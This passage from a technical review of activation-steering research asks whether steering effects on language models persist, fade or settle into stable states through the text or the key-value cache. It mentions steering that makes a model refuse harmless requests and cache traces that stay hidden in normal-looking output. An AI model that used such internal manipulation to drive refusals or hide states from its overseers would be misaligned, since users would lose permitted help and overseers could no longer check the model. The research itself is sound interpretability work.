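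In the Qwen model, the shifts for all tokens pointed in nearly the same direction one layer after the injection, with an average cosine similarity to their mean of at least 0.8. The similarity then fell, though it stayed above 0.3, and rose again near the top layers. But the shifts at later layers were almost perpendicular to the vectors that Sinii and colleagues had trained for those layers, so the early vector does not become the later one. At the last layer, the average shifts from nearly all injection layers had a similarity of 0.75 or more with each other. Training had rewarded all these vectors for the same thing, so one would expect them to affect the output similarly even if activations did not converge from different starting points.

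A shift perpendicular to the steering vector may still carry the same meaning. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that a concept's direction rotates with depth, and that directions from distant layers can be nearly perpendicular. The one exception was a risk-taking persona, whose directions kept a similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. This rotation makes it hard to tell whether activations are returning to their unsteered state. If the component along the original vector shrinks from layer to layer, the effect may be wearing off, or the model may now represent it in another direction.

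*Steering Awareness* suggests that this rotation is fairly regular across concepts. In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to notice steering, a single linear map plus a constant predicted the shift at the final layer from the injected vector. For concepts not used to fit the map, the predicted and actual shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.44 when the injected vector was only rescaled. A similar map worked nearly as well in the original model. The layers may just rotate the push by a fixed rule, with no basins involved. But a map that works across concepts may still fail across steering strengths, and a barrier would show up as a jump when the strength increases.

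### Adding a vector and taking it away

If a push moves an activation into a basin that holds it, the effect should last without the push. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested something close to this within a single forward pass. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B ten examples of a simple task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but scrambled the answers so they no longer demonstrated the task. They then steered the final token of the prompt with a function vector, an average of the outputs of a few attention heads on correct prompts. This made the models more likely to give the right answer.

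Next, they added the vector, v, at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Before the subtraction, the steered activation at the later layer differs from the unsteered one by v + w, where w is everything the layers in between added in response to v. After it, the difference is only w. If those layers have built a task state of their own, w should be enough to produce the right answer.

Shih and colleagues tested 14 vectors that had a clear effect, seven in each model. For all 14, subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless it came late in the network. Much of the effect first survived at blocks 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. By then, comparison vectors put through the same procedure also changed the answer, so the surviving effect may not be specific to the task. They conclude that there is no evidence that the push quickly becomes a self-sustaining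 task state.

This is strong evidence against a state that no longer depends on the vector, but weaker evidence against basins, because subtracting v is itself a push in the opposite direction. Suppose the two-well system from the first section rests at −1 and a single kick of 1.5 moves it to 0.5. It then rolls to +1 and would stay there. If we now subtract 1.5, it lands at −0.5 and rolls back to −1. Any kick between the minimum needed to cross the midpoint and four times that size is also large enough to undo the crossing, so the test would miss the second well.

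The vectors are large enough to make this a practical concern. In the two settings that Shih and colleagues examined most closely, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between a scrambled and a correct prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. If the layers had meanwhile moved the activation close to its position on a correct prompt, subtracting such a long vector would move it far away again.

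Another of their tests avoids this problem and is harder to reconcile with basins. At the steered layer only, they replaced the final token's activation with the one from the correct prompt. If there is a task basin at that layer, this should put the activation in it. As a benchmark, they made the same replacement at every remaining layer, which produced the right answer on all 64 prompts. The single replacement had 1.4% of the benchmark's effect in Qwen and a slightly negative effect in Llama. The full steering vector had 54% of the benchmark's effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but when they shrank it to the size of the natural difference, it had less than 2% in both models.

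One possible reason is that the scrambled examples are still in the context, so later layers attend to them again and can overwrite the new activation with information from them. Another is that the replacement, made at block 7 or 8, may have come before the model had identified a task at that token. Either way, the final token's activation at one layer does not determine what the model goes on to do.

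A single edit can have lasting effects when the model has learned to rely on the edited value. Shih and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to track a changing state and write it down after each move. They then altered the internal representation of one written state without changing the visible token. The model's next state followed from the altered value 80% of the time in the first version of the task and 91% in the second, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. In the second version, the model kept following the altered path about 86% of the time at each of the next three states, although by then the text also contained the new states.

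### Basins made of answers

Two other papers use "basin" for a process that develops as the model generates text. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled 20 answers to each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 of the prompts, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," the model gave both correct and false answers. Akarlar then swapped activations between correct and false runs at the first generated token. At the best layer for each direction, inserting an activation from a false run corrupted 87.5% of the correct runs, while inserting one from a correct run fixed only 33.3% of the false runs. Akarlar infers that false answers form a deep basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

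Much of this asymmetry has a simpler explanation. Fresh samples from the same prompts were correct only 10.4% of the time, so a swap that only sent a run back to chance would spoil most correct runs and repair few false ones. The controls with other activations tested only the repairs, and each figure comes from 24 trials. The repair rate is above chance, but the depth of the basin is still in doubt.

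Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, define an answer basin as the set of all continuations that give the same answer to a question. Its mass m(a) is their total probability. If 70% of a model's possible solutions to a problem end in "12", that basin has a mass of 0.7, however different the solutions are. Yu and colleagues propose that directions which seem to stand for correctness or safety actually track this mass. For steering along such a direction, they predict that if m(a) > m(b), then

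log [m′(a)/m(a)] > log [m′(b)/m(b)],

where m′ is the mass under steering. The more probable answer gains more, much as it would at a lower temperature.

They tested this in Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety, with a vector built from the difference between correct and wrong answers. The vector favoured whichever answer already had more mass, even when that answer was wrong. A vector can therefore strengthen whichever answer was already more likely. Someone who tested it only on questions the model usually gets right would mistake this for a push toward the truth. Many of their experiments use fixed lists of candidate answers, because in free text it is hard to decide which answers are the same and to estimate their probabilities.

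| Work | What belongs to a basin | What lies between two basins |
|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | Activations near a minimum of speed across a block of layers | A region that the layers stretch |
| Akarlar | Activations from which the next tokens lead to a correct answer, or to a false one | A boundary from which sampling can lead either way |
| Yu and colleagues | Whole continuations that give the same answer | Nothing; the basins only sort the outputs |

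Only the first two meanings involve dynamics. By definition, answer basins exist for every model and question, so their existence is not evidence of attractors. They also have no restoring force that could oppose steering or hold a steered answer in place.

Yu and colleagues' rule applies to directions built from different answers to the same question. The refusal vector comes from different requests, so the refusal experiment is compatible with the rule. But the experiment does show that the rule cannot hold for steering vectors in general. A refusal to explain why the sky is blue must have had very little mass before steering, yet the vector made the model refuse.

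The results of Finlayson and colleagues and Shih and colleagues are harder to reconcile. In the first study, moving one token's activation across a barrier changes the output, whereas in the second, moving it to its natural place for a task changes almost nothing. But the studies differ in the behaviours, the layers, the size of the push and how much context can pull the activation back. A direct comparison would run the add-then-subtract test on Llama's refusal vector and measure the speed around the activation after the subtraction, to see which basin it is in before the remaining layers act on it.

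## Does the effect last after steering is switched off?

Within a single forward pass, Shih and colleagues found no evidence that a push quickly produces a state that persists without it. Once steering stops, the next token starts from its embedding, the vector that the model stores for that token, and passes through the layers with nothing added. In the one-well system from the first section, by contrast, four fifths of the displacement remained at the next step. A transformer keeps only the text and the key-value cache between steps, so a past push can affect a later token only through those.

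### From a past push to a later token

Suppose someone adds a vector after layer 16 of a 32-layer model, but only while the model processes the last token of a prompt. As the first section described, that token's cache entries from layer 17 up stay altered. The first 16 layers process the next token just as they would process the same token without steering. At layer 17, its attention reads the altered entries, which shifts its activation and so slightly changes its keys and values from layer 18 on. Later tokens can therefore, in principle, carry the effect forward without further steering.

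The other way the effect can last is through the generated text. The shifted activation changes the model's output scores, so the model may sample a different word. That word joins the context, where every later token can attend to it at every layer.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that the shift from a one-token edit barely carries over to the next step, and concludes that steering has to be reapplied throughout generation. However, both the edit and this measurement were at layer 16. The edit alters cache entries only in the layers above it, so it could have affected the next token's activation at layer 16 only by changing which word was generated.

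How much a later token takes from an altered entry depends on the entry's share of attention. For a token with query q, position j has the share

a_j / Σ_i a_i, with a_i = exp(q·k_i / √d),

where k_i is the key at position i and d is the number of dimensions of the key. Every new token adds a positive term to the sum, so for a given query the share can only fall. With evenly spread attention, one edited token has 2% of it in a context of 50 tokens and 0.1% in a context of 1,000. If steering continues, new tokens bring altered entries of their own, and the combined share holds up.

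This decline is only a tendency, because each token has its own query and an attention head can pick out one position among thousands. This is also why an instruction in the prompt can still work late in a long answer. The effect of words written under steering, however, tends to grow as the text gets longer. If the model has started in Chinese, each further Chinese word makes the next one more likely to be Chinese.

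### Steering a single token

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested how much of the effect remains if steering stops almost immediately. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt and, in some versions, at the first few generated tokens. The idea came from a comparison with prompting, where an instruction appears only once but can still shape a long answer.

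Take one attention head, and let t be the last token of the prompt and p an instruction token that one might append. When a later token reads the context, t and p together add a_t v_t + a_p v_p to the head's weighted sum of values, and a_t + a_p to its total weight. A single steered token can stand in for both if it has

weight a′ = a_t + a_p and value v′ = (a_t v_t + a_p v_p) / (a_t + a_p).

Moving the activation of t part of the way toward that of p gives the right value, but the attention weight must be adjusted separately. This is possible if some direction in activation space changes how well the key fits the query without changing the value. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under this condition, some shift in activation reproduces the effect of the added token exactly.

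The proof holds the rest of the context fixed and covers one head in one layer, without normalisation or information about word order. An edit that works for one head may not work for the others. The match also depends on the query of the token attending to the context. It holds when the query changes in most directions, and otherwise the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from the set of queries that match. In the real attention layers of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, errors grew with this distance and tended to grow with the number of prompt or steered tokens. The theorem therefore shows that one edited token can have the same effect as an instruction on one head at one moment, but not how long the effect lasts once the two runs start to produce different words.

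A second result gives an exchange rate between the number of steered tokens and the strength of the push. Suppose one run adds λr at every position in a set S, and another adds βr at a single position j. If the pushes leave the attention weights unchanged, the two runs give the same head output when

β* = λ · (Σ_{i∈S} a_i) / a_j.

With 128 equally attended positions and λ = 0.1, β* is 0.1 × 128 = 12.8. Zhu and Zhu compared a push of 0.1 at 128 positions with single-token pushes of different strengths, using 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B. On average, the single-token push matched most closely when its strength was the one the formula gives for each case.

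However, no single push matches continued steering throughout an answer, because the push needed grows with the text. Continued steering adds a position to the set S at every step, so with equal attention the matching push would be 1 after ten tokens and 100 after a thousand. Layer normalisation, which the formula leaves out, also limits the effect of a large push. Zhu and Zhu measure strength in their behavioural tests in units of the typical activation length. On that scale, a push of 12.8 would be so much larger than the original activation that doubling it would change very little.

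For those tests they used ordinary mean-difference vectors, which only partly align with the pushes constructed in the proof. They steered Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing with positive sentiment, being polite, and two that concerned the format of the final answer to a mathematics problem. Besides adding the vector, they tried COAST, which rotates the activation to a set angle from the vector without changing the activation's length.

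Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, and it reduced the models' accuracy on general or mathematical questions less. On the refusal task, steering OLMo 3 7B for longer increased control modestly but lowered accuracy further. Part of full steering's disadvantage may come from how Zhu and Zhu chose the strength. For added vectors they considered only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and an intermediate value might have suited full steering better.

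The refusal, sentiment and politeness tests generate at most 512 tokens, and in all three the opening words largely determine the rest. In one example, Zhu and Zhu steered only the last prompt token of a harmful request, and the model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse. An unsteered model that began with "Sorry" would probably have refused too.

The format tasks are harder to explain in this way. In one, the answer must end with a line that gives the result in a box, and in the other, with a line that gives it in plain text. The steering vector is the mean difference between the last-token activations of problems with and without the format instruction. Brief steering still influenced how the model wrote the final line, even though the model reasoned for up to 4,096 tokens in between. The plain-text task is the better test because models tend to box mathematical answers anyway, and on that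 task steering worked better than the written instruction.

The text in between could still have carried the format, for example if the model wrote early on how it would present the result. Otherwise, an attention head had to attend back to the altered entries after a long stretch of reasoning. That is possible, since models follow written format instructions in the same way, but if attention were spread evenly, a single token among 4,000 would receive only 0.025% of it.

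Zhu and Zhu also tested whether weakening steering gradually works better than cutting it off. In OLMo 3 7B, they compared steering only a short prefix with a linear decline in strength, an exponential decline to 37% after 128 tokens, and two adaptive rules. One rule sets the strength by how much a trial push would change the next-token probabilities. The other uses a trained probe and steers harder when the activation shows less of the target concept. Several of these schedules gave more control than a short prefix in some tasks, but none was consistently better in both control and accuracy. Most of steering's effect in these tasks seems to depend on the first few tokens. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether a lasting internal state or the generated words sustain the effect after that.

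### Multiplication and Chinese after release

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, switched steering off partway through an answer and tried to find out what determined the rest of it. Each steering vector is the direction that a single MLP neuron writes into the residual stream. Steering with one neuron's direction makes Llama 3.1 8B multiply when a prompt asks for a sum, and steering with another's makes Qwen3-4B answer English questions in Chinese. Ten random neurons from each of the same layers had neither effect at matched strength.

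After steering was switched off, arithmetic mostly returned to normal, with multiplication persisting in only 8% to 33% of cases, but Chinese persisted in 83% to 100%. When Liu gave Qwen3-4B an opening in Chinese without any steering, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts. It never switched to Chinese from an ordinary English opening. Liu infers that the effect persists because the model continues the text already in its context, and that the neuron does not hold the model in a second stable state.

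The forced opening shows that Chinese words are enough to keep the model writing Chinese. The cache may also contribute, but a result of 11 out of 12 left little room to detect an additional effect. The two behaviours are only roughly comparable because they come from different models, layers and neurons. The samples are also small. If the release test used the same twelve prompts, 0.08 is one prompt and 0.33 is four.

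Still, the difference makes sense. Every word of a Chinese sentence is evidence of its language, whereas a steered calculation may leave only one wrong result in the text. The plus sign is still in the prompt, and any new calculation starts from it. Liu also found that multiplication never appeared before the eighth generated token at any of thirteen strengths, while Chinese appeared with the first token over most of the effective range. Steering therefore had less time to add multiplication to the text.

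Liu's other argument against a second stable state is weaker. As the push weakened toward the lowest effective strength, the delay before the switch to Chinese grew from 1 token to 96. Liu takes this as a sign of a continuous transition without hysteresis. But the two-well system from the first section has hysteresis and slows down in the same way, taking about 50 steps to cross the midpoint with a push of 0.05 and about 170 with a push of 0.04.

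Whether Chinese counts as an attractor depends on how the state is defined. If the state is the whole context, there is hysteresis, because the same unsteered model continues in English or Chinese depending on how the answer began. Liu argues against a different claim, that the activations have a second stable state independent of the words. Even when the state is the whole context, persistence alone does not make Chinese an attractor. The model would also have to return to Chinese after a disturbance, which one could test by inserting a single English sentence into the Chinese answer.

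### The same words with a different cache

Some experiments change the cache but not the words. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) try to make small models reason step by step. After the model has read the prompt, they add vectors to the stored keys and values of one token at every layer, then let it write normally. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 83.1% to 85.6% on a set of science questions and fell slightly from 76.3% to 75.8% on school mathematics. At first, such an edit can affect the output only through the cache. After a few sentences, the text also contains the new reasoning style, so either the cache or the text could be sustaining it.

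Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, avoided this by fixing the text in advance. They added a concept vector, such as one for "death" or "bread", while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a prepared exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept. By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such an injection, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

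Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. With a suitable prompt, the intermediate layers often showed which of nine concepts had been used for steering, though never when the concept was cats or bread. A trace of steering can therefore remain in the cache and barely affect the output until a later question makes the model use it, so it is risky to conclude from normal-looking text after steering is switched off that no trace is left.

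Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran the most complete cache swap so far in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They had a model describe two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. They steered it toward positive or negative emotion while it described one of the places. Then they switched steering off and asked it to choose between the two places. They computed each choice twice, once with the original cache and once with a cache that the unsteered model had built by rereading the same words.

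With the reread cache, the model still favoured the place it had described more positively, so the words alone had an effect. The original cache usually increased this effect. In a second version, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering, and Berg and Kaiser applied the vector only while it reread the passages about one place. The cache shifted the choice by about as much as before, although the words were the same in every condition. They could also reverse the choice by steering against the tone of the words while rebuilding the cache. The cache had a clear effect in five of the seven models they tested, and random directions had much smaller effects.

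Conditions in this experiment favoured the cache, because steering covered about half of the context and the choice came right after the last description. The model also made only a single choice between two names, which is weak evidence about whether it would keep up a gloomy tone for a page. For longer distances, Berg and Kaiser cite work by Scott Sauers and others, who detected traces of short emotional pushes in the activations hundreds of tokens later, but such traces may be too weak to change the writing.

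Sparser steering had a much smaller lasting effect in *VERS* (2026), a study that shortens a model's mathematical reasoning by discouraging paragraphs that begin with doubts such as "Wait". It steers only at paragraph breaks, so about 1% of tokens come directly after an edit. The study ran 1.93 million tokens of steered answers through Qwen3-1.7B twice, with and without the edits, and compared each token's probability in the two runs. The median ratio between the two probabilities was 793 for tokens directly after an edit and 1.00 for all other tokens, which the edits could affect only through the cache. For 99.1% of those other tokens, the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.2.

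This is good evidence that the cache has little effect on ordinary tokens. But the doubts that the vector suppresses appear at the start of paragraphs, and in these runs every paragraph start was steered. Testing whether the cache also suppresses the next "Wait" would require turning steering off and looking at the paragraph breaks that follow.

### How to separate the two routes

A behaviour should sustain itself through the text if nearly every word displays it and the prompt does not repeatedly cue a different behaviour. The language the model writes in meets both conditions, and a polite or cheerful tone probably does too. The earlier text must also remain in the context. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) disturbs a model with inserted text instead of a vector. When old text dropped out of the context, even the longest insertion made the model settle in the new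 direction in only 16% or 39.5% of runs, depending on how the outputs were grouped. When all the text stayed, about half the runs settled in the new direction once the insertion reached about 1,500 tokens.

A lack of doubt leaves a much fainter trace in the text than a change of language does, because it shows only as missing words. The format of a final answer may leave no trace before the last line. If these behaviours persist after steering is switched off, the cache is more likely than the text to be carrying them, so they are better test cases than language.

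A full test would cross the two routes:

| Words written before release | Cache at release | If the words carry the effect | If the cache carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under steering | Original | It lasts | It lasts |
| Under steering | Rebuilt by the unsteered model | It lasts | It disappears |
| Without steering | Built with the vector added | It disappears | It lasts |
| Without steering | Ordinary | No effect | No effect |

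Both routes may contribute, as they did in the choices between places, in which case the second and third rows would each show part of the effect. The third row also needs a control with random vectors, because adding a vector while the model reads words it would not have written under steering creates an unusual cache. *Knowledge Packs* (2026), which steers by editing stored values, points out that no text would produce such a state.

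The test isolates the cache's effect only for the first token after steering is switched off. If the model was steered to be cheerful, the altered cache leads it to write cheerful words, and those words then become the main influence on the tone of later text. To measure the cache's effect over more tokens, one can feed every run the same neutral continuation and check at regular intervals how likely the steered behaviour is to come next. If that likelihood falls as the continuation grows, the altered cache entries are losing their influence.

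Zhu and Zhu's format task would be a good first test. One could steer the model for one token, let it reason, stop it just before the final line, and have the unsteered model reread everything. If the model still uses the format, the reasoning contains the instruction in some form, perhaps one that a human reader would miss. Otherwise, the instruction was held in the cache.

In that second case, a further swap would show where the cache held the information about the format. This swap would restore the steered token's original keys and values but keep those of all later tokens. If the format then disappears, the model had been relying on the steered token's fixed entries. If the format persists, later tokens had copied the information into their own entries. A stable internal state would need that kind of renewal, because the model computes new activations for every token.

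## Does steering fade while it is kept on?

Continuous steering adds the vector again at every new token, whereas a single push is never renewed from outside. As in the one-well system, the effect can then fade only if the push weakens or whatever opposes it grows stronger. The growing text might cause either. It might also strengthen the push, since each new token attends to earlier tokens that received the vector too. In experiments so far, the steered behaviour usually lasts, and the quality of the text declines first.

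### How a constant push can grow

Adding a vector after layer 16 at every generated token changes the keys and values cached for those tokens. The vector then affects each later token twice, once directly and once through attention, which returns an average of the shifted values.

A toy calculation gives a feel for the size of this. Assume that at each of the 15 layers above the steered one, attention adds to a token's shift 5% of the average shift among the tokens it reads. If steered tokens get a share s of the attention, the shift at the top is about

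(1 + 0.05 s)^15

times what the direct push alone would give. For the first steered token after a 100-token prompt, s is about 1% and the factor is 1.01. After 300 steered tokens, s is 75% and the factor is about 1.7. It never exceeds 2.1, however long the text gets, because attention averages the values and does not add them up.

The 5% figure is invented, and real layers may feed back some of the shift with the opposite sign, which would weaken steering. But if attention is spread evenly, most of the change comes early, while the steered text is overtaking the prompt in length, and then it levels off. A written instruction, by contrast, tends to lose influence as the answer grows, because its share of attention falls.

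*VERS* cites work by Diancheng Kang and others in which steering at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns. Their remedy is to intervene in attention. This alone does not break the feedback, because attention's output enters the residual stream and changes the keys and values of the layers above. To stop the build-up, the cached keys and values have to stay free of the steering. One way is to process each token twice, once with the vector to pick the next word and once without it to fill the cache, which would roughly double the compute. Another is to put the steering into a few fixed cache entries that every token can read, as with an instruction. Those entries would not accumulate, but their share of attention would tend to shrink.

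### Twenty turns with the vector on

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, left steering on throughout 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. They tested five concepts, including islands, mathematical operations and negative criticism of art, with six opening prompts each, for a total of 30 conversations per method. The user's later messages followed a fixed script that fitted any subject and referred back to earlier replies, so the model had to keep using the context.

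A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and separately for fluency, and a score of at least 1 counted as a pass. The table compares the average over the first three replies with the average over the last three. The last column is derived from the two before it.

| Method | On-concept | Fluent | Both | On-concept among fluent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% | 55% → 77% |
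| RepE | 30% → 34% | 39% → 6% | 15% → 2% | 38% → 33% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% | 63% → 49% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% | 91% → 71% |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS) | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% | 95% → 96% |

CAA is the mean-difference method of Panickssery and colleagues. RepE uses the main direction in which activations for the concept deviate from the average of the others. Linear-AcT shifts and rescales each coordinate of the activations at several layers so that they resemble those from text that contains the concept. The system prompt told the model to focus on incorporating the concept throughout its responses.

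CAA's combined score lost most of its value, mainly because the model got stuck in repetition loops and fluency fell from 65% to 13%. The share of on-concept replies hardly changed, but the judge was told to ignore grammar and coherence when scoring the concept, so a loop of concept words still counted. Among fluent replies, the concept was no less common at the end, although only about 12 of 90 replies were fluent by then. Fluency therefore collapsed under CAA and RepE, with little sign that the steering itself faded.

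The system prompt is the clear case of fading in this table. Every reply stayed fluent, but the concept disappeared from a fifth of them. Linear-AcT may also have faded a little, since it lost some fluency and the concept appeared in a smaller share of the fluent replies. The samples are small for such distinctions. Each concept accounts for a fifth of the conversations, so a drop of 20 points could come from one concept alone. A weakening from a score of 2 to 1 would not show up in the table.

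The judge is another source of error. When 23 people rated single replies from a separate test, they ranked the steering methods in the same order as the judge, but their fluency ratings for individual replies correlated only weakly with the judge's (0.19). This probably matters less for loops, because both the judge and the human raters were instructed to give repetitive text a 0.

Two choices in the set-up may have made CAA look worse. Xenos and colleagues tuned every steering method on the first reply, where CAA was already close to breaking down. Weaker steering might have kept the text fluent for longer, but it would have expressed the concept less strongly. They also used greedy decoding without a repetition penalty, which makes loops more likely. But the unsteered model stayed fluent in every reply under the same settings, so greedy decoding alone did not cause the loops.

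CCS, the method that Xenos and colleagues propose, adds its vector in the same way as CAA and differs in how it builds the vector. A mean difference picks up everything that distinguishes the two sets of example texts, including topic and style. CCS starts from the difference between the concept's mean activation, μ_t, and the average of the means of many concepts, μ_G. For each concept c, it then computes a matrix S_c, the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over that concept's activations h. This matrix records how far the activations spread from μ_G in each direction. With S̄ for the average matrix of all the other concepts, CCS forms

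A = S_t − r S̄,

where r sets how heavily to penalise directions that the other concepts share. The eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the target's activations spread widely and the others' do not. CCS keeps the part of μ_t − μ_G that lies along the top k of them and discards the rest.

To test whether the projection removes topic, Xenos and colleagues took about 90% of their example texts from one cluster of topics. Without the projection, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and its steering score fell by 46%. The CCS vector had a similarity of 0.07, and its score fell by 12%.

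If the irrelevant part of a vector causes much of the damage, CCS leaves less of it to accumulate with each token. That would explain why its replies stayed fluent for longer, but the 20-turn test does not isolate this cause. Xenos and colleagues link the decline of the other methods to edits that persist in the cache. The looping text also stays in the context, where the model can continue it. In the toy calculation, most of the cache's effect is already present after one 300-token reply, so the text would account for much of the later decline. One could test this by recomputing the cache without steering before each reply, then steering only the new tokens. If the loops continued, the text alone would be enough to sustain them.

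Another report of fading also concerns something closer to a prompt than to a steering vector. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) condense a person's backstory into a vector and feed it to the model as a few artificial input tokens. They write in an appendix that the persona's signal weakens as the dialogue grows and that the replies revert to the base model's generic views. The evidence is thin. They sorted about 400 failures into four types and attributed 36.25% to this kind of drift, but they didn't measure the drift turn by turn, and a breakdown of failures can't show how often the persona holds. Still, one would expect the influence of fixed input tokens to fade as their share of attention shrinks.

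### Steering against an instruction

Steering may be more likely to fade if the model's instructions keep demanding another behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty or compassion while a system prompt told it to be dishonest or dismissive. In 20 five-turn conversations, the model had instructions to conceal several aspects of a failure, and an unsteered copy playing the user asked about one aspect per turn. In another 40 ten-turn conversations, the copy played a person in emotional distress.

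The instruction stayed in the context throughout, yet steering kept the model honest or compassionate to the end. A fixed push at every token did this but produced the most repetition. Under this method, coherence held up over the five-turn conversations but declined over the ten-turn ones. The unsteered conversations had less repetition, though some is normal because a longer conversation has more earlier text to repeat.

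Two selective methods avoided the loss of coherence. Both compute ρ, the component of a token's activation along the steering direction, and act only if ρ is below a threshold m that separates the two kinds of answer. One method moves ρ to a fixed target. The other reflects it across the threshold, to 2m − ρ at its standard strength, so a token just below the threshold gets only a slight push. If the steered text already keeps the activations above the threshold, neither method changes them.

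But the selective methods could hide fading. If the instruction to be dismissive had a stronger effect as the conversation went on, ρ would fall further and these methods would apply larger corrections. The trait would look stable, and only the size of the corrections would reveal the change. The fixed push tests fading more directly, and it kept the model compassionate for all ten turns. However, after a few compassionate replies, the context contains examples of compassion as well as the instruction to be dismissive, and the model may partly be continuing its own examples.

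### Fifty steered paragraphs

Testing steering within a single long answer avoids the influence of a user's messages. *VERS*, which suppresses expressions of doubt such as "Wait" in mathematical reasoning, tests whether steering's effect depends on the position in the answer. On 120 questions, it added a vector with the same norm as the activation at every paragraph break, about 36 times per answer.

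Without steering, 16% of the first five paragraphs and 39% to 47% of later ones opened with a doubt. With steering, the share was at most 0.5% in every group of paragraphs, including the last (paragraphs 31 to 50), so the effect did not fade. Adding a random vector of the same length in the same places left the shares close to those of the unsteered model. The prose did not get worse during the steered answers either, as repetition fell and paragraphs stayed about the same length.

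Other tests of the method did show drawbacks. On competition problems, steering lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by 7 percentage points, and the model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers. The count of doubts includes only English words, so it can miss doubts expressed in Chinese. For questions on a standard mathematics test that the model answered correctly both with and without steering, a blinded judge accepted 83.5% of the steered answers and 85% of the unsteered ones as worked examples for a student. Steering seems to have harmed the reasoning on hard problems more than the prose.

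Moderate fading is also hard to detect when steering removes nearly every doubt. If the steering had lost a third of its strength by the 50th paragraph, it might still have suppressed almost all of them. A test with weaker steering would be more sensitive. At a quarter of the strength, a similar version of the method removed only about half of the doubts, which leaves room for the effect to grow or shrink. Steering also shortens the answers, so fewer of them reach the later paragraphs, and those that do probably come from harder questions.

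The result may not apply to steering at every token, because paragraph breaks made up only 3% to 5% of the tokens in this test. In the toy calculation, steering 4% of tokens multiplies the push by 1.03, whereas steering every token can double it. This fits the direct measurement in the last section, where cached edits barely changed the probabilities of ordinary tokens.

Sparse steering also leaves the model 20 to 30 unsteered tokens between pushes, in which it can return to normal prose. Each push comes right before the word that would express the doubt, so steering the other tokens would add little. A cheerful tone doesn't depend on one point in the text, because any word can add to it or spoil it. A fair comparison would use the same vector and behaviour throughout, steering at every token in some runs and only at paragraph breaks in others.

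### Loops and answers that break off

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* examines how CAA fails in Llama 3.1 8B across seven alignment-related behaviours. It distinguishes repetition collapse from truncation collapse, in which the answer breaks off early, and finds that collapse sets in abruptly. The risk depends on the behaviour and on whether the model is steered toward or away from it, so steering strength alone cannot predict when the text will break down.

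The smooth fall in CAA's average fluency over 20 turns could therefore come from averaging sudden breakdowns that happen at different turns. Truncation affects the measurements differently, because an answer that stops after one sentence may show the steered behaviour perfectly well but gives no evidence of whether the behaviour would have lasted.

Steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and preserved the effect, consistent with Zhu and Zhu's findings for short prefixes. Once the behaviour is present in the text, continued steering may degrade the output more than it helps control it.

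A loop may not need the push either, since unsteered models also fall into loops. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) lists several explanations, including feedback (each repetition of a phrase makes the next more likely), repetitive training data, and tokens that many other tokens tend to lead to. The paper links loops to a geometric collapse of the path that the activations follow during generation. A constant vector could easily start the feedback, since it tends to favour the same words at every step. Sparse steering can also lead to loops. In *VERS*, a push twice as long as the activation made the largest Qwen3 model (235 billion parameters) run to the token limit in 39% of its answers.

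If continuous steering leads a model into an attractor, that attractor is more likely to be a repetition loop than the model's default behaviour. One could test this by inserting an unrelated sentence into the loop and checking whether the model starts repeating itself again. If it still did so after steering was turned off, the loop would no longer depend on the steering vector.

### Strength is not time

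*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the damage from strong steering to activations being pushed out of the region where they naturally lie. Later layers have learned to process activations from that region and handle others less reliably. The paper calls this validity decay, but the term refers to a decline as steering gets stronger, not as it continues over time.

They measured it with pairs of prewritten answers to the same question, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite. Let P₊ and P₋ be the probabilities the steered model gives these two answers. Preference, log(P₊/P₋), measures how far the model leans toward the concept. Utility is the log-odds of P₊ + P₋, the total probability of a sensible answer of either kind. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, preference at first rose roughly in proportion to the steering strength m, then levelled off. Utility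 was highest near m = 0 and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction.

To describe these curves, Xu and colleagues introduce a validity factor. For positive m it is

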